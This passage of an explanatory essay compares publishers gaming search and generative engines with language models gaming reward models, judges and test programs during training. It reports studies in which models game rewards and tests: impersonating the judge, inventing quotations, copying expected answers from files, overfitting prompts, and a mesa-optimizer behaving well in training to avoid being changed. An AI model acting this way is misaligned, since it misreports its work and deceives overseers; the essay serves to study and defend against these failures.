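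False labels are a serious objection to labeling pages as sponsored. If 5% of cited pages have a hidden sponsor, and a detector catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the rest, about half of its labels will be wrong. *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* therefore recommends labeling only on clear signals, such as sponsorship tags and affiliate links. But a company that wants to hide its influence can leave these out, so the labels would mostly fall on those who already disclose their ties. Audits don't depend on such signals, but they can't show who paid for the exposure that sources gain.

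### Comparing the levers

Few of these studies let agents look for a way around the designer's measures, so the possible responses below are partly conjecture.

| Lever | What the designer needs to know | What it costs honest agents | How an adaptive agent might respond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delivery-Evidence Credit | Which documents past answers used, and which requests are comparable | Newcomers have no evidence to show, and some useful sites lose a place | Retitle documents to fit likely requests, or exaggerate in its first profile |
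| Hiding the rule | How agents will guess it | Misdirected effort and wrongful rejection, especially for people with few connections | Pool past decisions with others, or practice on a stand-in ranker |
| Rewarding variety | Who might want each item, and how cheaply creators can change it | Less exposure for a good item that resembles others | Add superficial differences |
| Adding documents | How many publishers and topics there are | More effort on each topic to stay first | Drop a topic, or aim exactly at the minimum |
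| Paying creators | The quality of each page and what it costs to make | No payment for the lowest-ranked page, however honest | Inflate whatever the search engine uses to measure quality |
| Disclosure and audits | Which sources have commercial ties | False labels and lost trust | Remove sponsorship tags, or promote the product through other people's posts |

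## What carries over to AI systems that optimize against other AI systems?

Developers also train language models against learned scores. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a reward model fitted to people's choices between answers. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) surveys such methods and uses "reward model" broadly, to include a language model acting as a judge or a program that tests code. The scores can guide training, or help choose or revise answers without changing the model's weights.

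| In a ranking system | In AI training |
| --- | --- |
| Ranker | Reward model, AI judge or checking program |
| Publisher or seller | The model in training |
| Edited page | The model's answer |
| Cost of an edit | Penalty for moving away from the starting model |
| Retraining on clicks | Collecting preferences on the latest model's answers and refitting the reward model |

Goodhart's law carries over directly. The best-of-100 calculation applies to answers as well as to toasters, because it doesn't depend on who produces the items. Other results rely on features of markets that AI training lacks.

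### Where the comparison breaks down

A developer can choose a model's starting weights, stop training at any point and return to an earlier copy, whereas a search engine can't decide how publishers start out or undo their edits. The developer also wants the model to change for the better, while the Jury in strategic classification tries to judge Contestant as it was before it changed. The raised cut-off for the training course is therefore less relevant here than the work on which rewards make honest effort worthwhile.

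An AI system that optimizes against another often has no rivals. The endless overtaking between publishers, the cycles and the specialization all require rivals, so there is no reason to expect them when developers train a single model against a fixed reward model. They could appear if developers train several models against each other.

AI systems face no natural penalty for gaming. The cut-off of 0.7 worked because coaching was expensive and unqualified applicants needed more of it. In RLHF, the usual substitute is the KL penalty, which can be tiny. In the experiment on repeated retraining described below, it was 0.0001 per unit of KL divergence, so the penalty for a divergence of 200 was only 0.02. The KL penalty also penalizes any move away from the starting model, whether or not the change is honest. A confident wrong answer may be closer to what the starting model would write than a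 correct proof is.

Finally, readers can leave, but a reward model scores every answer it receives. In Immorlica and colleagues' model, creators had to add quality along with clickbait because readers would otherwise leave. If readers could not leave, creators would use only clickbait, since it raises engagement with less effort, and the best content would no longer have the most clickbait. Users of a finished chatbot can leave, but this affects training only if developers collect data on it and use that data.

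### Retraining the reward model

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the closest test of repeated retraining. Each of their four rounds had the same steps:

1. The latest language model wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions.
2. A "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters chose the better answer, standing in for human labelers.
3. The researchers trained a new, much smaller reward model on these choices.
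4. They trained a language model with 410 million parameters against the new reward model.

They compared several ways of reusing earlier data, earlier reward models and earlier language models, and ran nearly every version with eight random seeds.

In the first round, the gold score fell sharply below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive beyond that point if the language model restarted from its original weights each round. The reward model's scores also moved closer to the gold scores with each round. But most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

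Training each reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked best. By the last round, the reward model had four times as much data, which helps in itself. But reward models trained on only the latest 1,000 comparisons also led to much better results than in the first round, so fresh answers seem to help even when the amount of data stays the same.

The weights the language model started from in each round also mattered. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's model instead of restarting, it overoptimized again in the second round. Its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds, partly because long training had reduced the variety of its answers. Starting partway between the old and new weights improved the average result but did not rescue the runs that had overoptimized badly. A developer can avoid this problem by going back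 to the original weights, but a search engine can't return web pages to an earlier state.

These results are encouraging, but four rounds don't establish that the process reaches a stable point. The convergence theorem for repeated retraining doesn't establish it either, because nobody measured how sensitive the data were to changes in the reward model. Like the earlier experiments with a gold model, this experiment also can't show the effect of human labelers' mistakes.

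### When retraining reinforces an error

*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) gives reasons to be less optimistic. It treats the RLHF loop as a Stackelberg game in which the language model moves first by committing to a way of answering, and the reward model then fits the resulting data.

A language model that planned ahead would consider how its answers affect the next reward model. In the simplest version, it would value an answer at roughly

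r − (r − U) × k,

where r is the reward model's score, U is the answer's true value and k is how strongly retraining on the answer changes its own score. Suppose k is 0.2. An answer that scores 8 but is really worth 5 then counts as 7.4, less than an answer that scores 7.5 and deserves it. This correction needs accurate labels. If the labelers made the same mistake as the reward model, retraining would not lower the score, and planning ahead would not help.

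Standard training uses only r, so it favors the overrated answer. Gauthier and colleagues show that this can lead to "alignment collapse", in which the language model exploits the reward model's errors and retraining on the resulting answers reinforces those errors. In a simulation with a small neural network as the reward model, standard training approached the best behavior and then drifted away, while training with the correction reached it. Collapse was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the goal.

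They also tested the correction on a language model with 1 billion parameters, using another AI model to compare answers to 817 questions. The model trained with the correction won 440 comparisons against the one with standard training and lost 256. But this version consulted the simulated labeler when choosing answers to train on, so it had extra information about the goal. A more practical version, which estimated the reward model's errors from recent changes in its scores, won 242 comparisons, lost 201 and tied 374.

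Gauthier and colleagues' results may differ from Wolf and colleagues' because of memory and restarts. Wolf and colleagues' best method kept every earlier comparison and restarted from the original language model each round. In the simulation where Gauthier and colleagues saw collapse, the reward model trained on only the 50 most recent examples, and the agent continued from where it had left off.

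### Optimizing against a copy of an engine

An agent can also optimize against a learned imitation of another learned system. This is nested optimization, because the agent's target is itself the product of optimization. *AgenticGEO* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) does this for publishers who want generative engines to use their pages. Testing every draft on the engine is expensive, so *AgenticGEO* trains a small language model, the critic, to predict how much a given rewriting strategy would raise a page's visibility in the engine's answers.

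After some initial training on the engine's past responses, the system repeats four steps:

1. Another language model creates new rewriting strategies by varying old ones.
2. The critic selects the most promising strategies, and the system adds a few at random.
3. The engine answers queries using the rewritten pages, which reveals how well those strategies really work.
4. The system retrains the critic on these results.

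The random choices give the critic feedback on strategies it doesn't already rate highly. Without such feedback, a recommender can keep choosing whatever scored well early on. After training, the critic selects up to three successive rewrites for each page without querying the engine.

With one engine, this raised the visibility score from 20.21 to 25.48, compared with 23.92 for the best competing method. Yuan and colleagues also report that the system kept 98.1% of its best performance with only 41.2% of the engine feedback. But an unoptimized page already scored 20.21, so the system kept about 91% of the gain, which is still a good result.

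The critic was less reliable on unfamiliar material. On a scale where 100 means matching the engine's best strategy, its top choice before the repeated updates scored 84 on the collection it had trained on, 78 on short web passages, and 68 on shopping pages. Even so, the full system raised the visibility of shopping pages from 18.01 to 26.58, perhaps because many strategies helped and the critic's choice didn't have to be the best one.

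All these scores measure visibility. Yuan and colleagues checked that the rewritten pages kept a similar meaning, but did not check whether searchers got more useful answers.

### How much gain survives a chain

Suppose people's ratings correlate at 0.8 with a page's usefulness, an engine's choices correlate at 0.8 with those ratings, and a critic's predictions correlate at 0.8 with the engine's choices. If everything is normally distributed and each step adds independent error, the critic's predictions correlate with usefulness at 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51.

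Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula that turns this correlation into a gain. When a designer picks the highest-scoring of several candidates, the expected true gain is

h² × σ × κ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the scores, h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ is the expected maximum of that many standard normal values. A perfect score would give h × σ × κ. Selection therefore keeps a share h of the possible gain, and h is the correlation between score and goal.

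The table applies this to the best of 100 candidates. In its last column, each score is assumed to equal the previous one plus an error, so that all the gains are in the same units.

| Links between goal and score | Correlation with goal | Real gain | Gain according to the score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 2.51 | 2.51 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 2.01 | 3.13 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 1.60 | 3.92 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 1.28 | 4.90 |

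With three links, about half the real gain remains, while the apparent gain nearly doubles. Searching ten times as many candidates doesn't make up for the loss. The best of 1,000 candidates with three links brings a real gain of 1.66, less than the best of 100 with one link.

### Why real chains differ

Errors in real systems are often related. If each link has a correlation of 0.8, the correlation with the goal can be anywhere from 0.28 to 1 after two links, and as low as −0.35 after three. The worst cases occur when every step exaggerates the same flaw. For example, people might slightly overrate confident writing, the engine might favor it more than people do, and the critic might favor it even more. Each stand-in would resemble the one before it, but the last could still favor worse pages. A three-link chain can do better than the 0.51 expected from unrelated errors if a later step corrects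 an earlier error, or if the designer retrains the critic directly on readers' ratings, which removes a link.

An AI judge's correlation with the truth across all answers can also be a misleading guide to how well it chooses between answers to the same prompt. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (Kim, 2026) describes an experiment by Landesberg in which a judge had an overall correlation of 0.47 with the truth. Choosing answers by its scores captured only 21% of the available improvement, because the judge often gave ties and ranked answers to the same prompt poorly. Asking it to compare answers in pairs raised the share to 61%.

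Kim tested a similar problem by having a language model convert pictures of tables into web code. The model made eight versions of each table, using a judge's comments to revise its work. For 476 financial tables, always choosing the best version would have raised accuracy by 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1. The versions the judge scored highest were 0.006 less accurate than the first attempts, even with the most favorable way of breaking ties. For 272 tables from more varied documents, choosing the versions the judge scored highest achieved 28% of the possible gain.

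Hu and Tang studied language models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept each new version that scored better on a small set of test questions. The first rewrite often helped, but after that only 4 to 39% of rewrites were real improvements. When the models reused the same 16 questions throughout, their final scores on those questions were 13 to 20 percentage points higher than their accuracy on 600 other questions. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points. Hu and Tang recommend testing the first and latest instructions on questions not used to select them. With 64 such questions, the estimated gain is right on average, but a single estimate is typically off by about 6 points.

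A designer may also overestimate how reliable the judge is to begin with. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a judge matched human labels exactly on 80% of the 15 cases used to tune its instructions, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54.

### Gaming without training

A model can game a judge without any change to its weights. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 revise 23 college application essays, with the same model as author and judge. The judge scored each essay and suggested changes, the author rewrote it, and they repeated this five times. People with a humanities background also scored the essays, using the same guidelines.

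With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell at the end. A separate copy of GPT-3.5 that saw each essay without the earlier conversation gave scores close to the human ones, so the conversation was an important cause of the gap, beyond any general weakness in GPT-3.5's judgment. When author and judge saw different amounts of the history, the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores was no longer statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suspect that a shared history leads author and judge to misread the guidelines in the same way.

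GPT-4 showed a smaller gap, but newer models haven't eliminated the problem. *COBALT* (2026) gave language models incorrect tests as feedback on their code. The models could not change the tests, but even the latest ones often gamed them by revising their programs to pass.

Agents with access to files can game a test more directly. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* reports that self-improving agents found the expected answers to a contract-analysis test and copied them, scoring 100% (47 out of 47). Without access to tools, the same system scored 68.1%.

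Wahi compares gaming through training, choosing among answers and revising prompts. Which method is most exposed depends partly on which answers the judge gets wrong. If the judge overrates an answer that the starting model almost never writes, choosing among ten answers will rarely find it, but training may make it common. We therefore can't rank the methods by risk using their distance from the starting model. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* proposes "hedging" when choosing among answers, which means relying less on the score.

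### Learned optimizers

Nested optimization can also mean that training produces a model that is itself an optimizer, searching for actions that serve a goal of its own. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) consider this possibility in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* and call such a model a mesa-optimizer.

The chain calculation doesn't cover this risk, because the model's goal need not be a noisy copy of the training score. If accurate listings always score highest during training, a model that aims for accuracy and one that aims for high scores would behave the same way, so even a perfect training score wouldn't reveal which goal a model had learned. The two models would differ only after deployment, if a misleading listing could score higher. Hubinger and colleagues also warn that a model with a different goal might behave well during training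 to avoid being changed.

An AI system can learn to game a reward model without having a goal of its own, because training can strengthen any behavior that earns a high score.

### Debate training

Another model can help a weak judge by pointing out mistakes. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026) tested this on mathematics problems, where the researchers could check the answers. A solver wrote a solution, a critic argued against it, and a less capable language model judged whether the final answer was correct. The judge voted eight times. If six votes went to the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The same model learned both roles, while the judge stayed fixed.

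Without a critic, the solver soon learned to game the judge. It wrote comments in the voice of the judge or a critic, used authoritative language, and claimed that the problems were flawed. Impersonation appeared in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's scores kept rising while accuracy fell.

Accuracy peaked at 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one, and 77.3% when the solver trained on the true answers, so debate closed 45% of the gap. Debate also kept accuracy near its peak as training continued. Kenton and colleagues consider this more important than the two-point gain, because a developer who can't check the answers doesn't know when to stop training.

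The critic can also game the judge. In early experiments without word limits, critics wrote long arguments and won almost every time. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle errors. With a weaker judge, critics invented quotations, and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply brought accuracy close to that of debate with the normal judge.

Debate doesn't always reduce gaming. Kenton and colleagues describe similar experiments by Wells and colleagues in which accuracy improved but critics increasingly exploited the judge. They suggest that those problems were too easy for the models, which left little room to learn honest skills.

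Comparing two solutions side by side led to worse gaming than judging them one at a time, although pairwise comparison had helped in Landesberg's experiment. A method that picks better answers once may therefore still fail when a model trains against it. All of Kenton and colleagues' results concern mathematics, and a judge may find persuasive errors harder to spot where no answer is clearly right.

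### When the checking program is wrong

Developers often replace the judge with a program that compares an answer with a known solution or runs code against tests. Such a program can also accept wrong answers, such as code that passes every test but fails on an untested input. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) proved in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that the training record alone can't reveal these errors.

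Suppose the program accepts only correct answers in one case, while half the answers it accepts in another case are wrong. If its verdicts are the same in both cases, the model trains in the same way and leaves the same record. A monitor that relies only on that record can't tell the cases apart, so it needs separate evidence about which answers are correct.

The outcome also depends on the share of wrong answers among those the program initially accepts. In one simulation, correctness rose when that share was 10%, rose and then fell when it was 30%, and fell throughout when it was 50%. Accepted wrong answers earn the same reward as correct ones, so training can reinforce them more as they become more common.

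Moya and colleagues then trained a small language model to replace digits in a sequence, using a program that checked only the last two. Each prompt included a hint that was wrong except for those two digits. After training, the program accepted 99.4% of the answers, but only 2.2% were correct. When they audited a random quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to correct the training, 95.2% of answers were correct. Auditing every accepted answer raised this to 97.2%.

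This test favored audits because the labels were always right and the model kept using the same shortcut, which the researchers had taught it beforehand. Rarer and more varied errors would be harder to catch. If one accepted answer in a thousand contained a unique error, auditing a quarter of the accepted answers would miss that error 75% of the time.

### Combining several rewards

A developer who wants answers that are both correct and short may reward a model for each. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) showed that adding the two rewards together can ruin correctness even when each reward measures what it should.

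Suppose a guess is always short and is correct 10% of the time, while a worked solution is correct 91% of the time but short only 10% of the time. With one point for each quality, a guess earns 1.10 on average and a worked solution 1.01, so training favors guessing. The distortion index compares the weight a system gives each quality with the weight its designer gives it, but here the two would match exactly if the developer valued correctness and brevity equally. Even if correctness matters more, as it usually does, training can still favor the easier reward.

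Giving brevity a smaller weight makes guessing less rewarding, but it may not help on hard questions. With weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for brevity, a guess gets an average reward of only 0.19, compared with 0.83 for a worked solution. But Li and colleagues used a common training method that compares several answers to the same question and rescales their rewards to a standard spread. If every answer to a hard question is wrong, the answers differ only in brevity, and rescaling gives that difference its full effect whatever the weight.

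They solved the problem by rewarding brevity only when the answer was correct. A short correct answer earned 1, a long correct answer 0.5, and any wrong answer 0. The results below are for a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Reward | Problems solved in at least one of four attempts | Average length in tokens | Answers both correct and short |
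| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 | 11.8% |
| Equal weights | 22.0% | 9 | 20.7% |
| 0.9 for correctness, 0.1 for brevity | 21.3% | 9 | 20.0% |
| Brevity counts only if correct | 58.1% | 175 | 33.2% |

In another test, models got extra reward for giving a negative number as the final answer, although the correct answer was negative for only about 5% of problems. A weight of 0.1 was low enough to protect the 4-billion-parameter model, but a smaller model ended up giving negative answers almost every time. Lower weights only delayed the change in the smaller model.

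Rewarding brevity only when the answer is correct works rather like readers leaving a page that isn't worth their time, because a trick earns nothing without quality. The developer must know which reward to put first. Li and colleagues suggest training briefly on each reward alone and putting first the one that changes the model least. This method picked correctness in every test, but they note that a small change doesn't guarantee that a reward matches the goal. The rule also relies on an accurate check of correctness. If the checking program looked only at the last two digits, a short wrong answer could still earn full marks.
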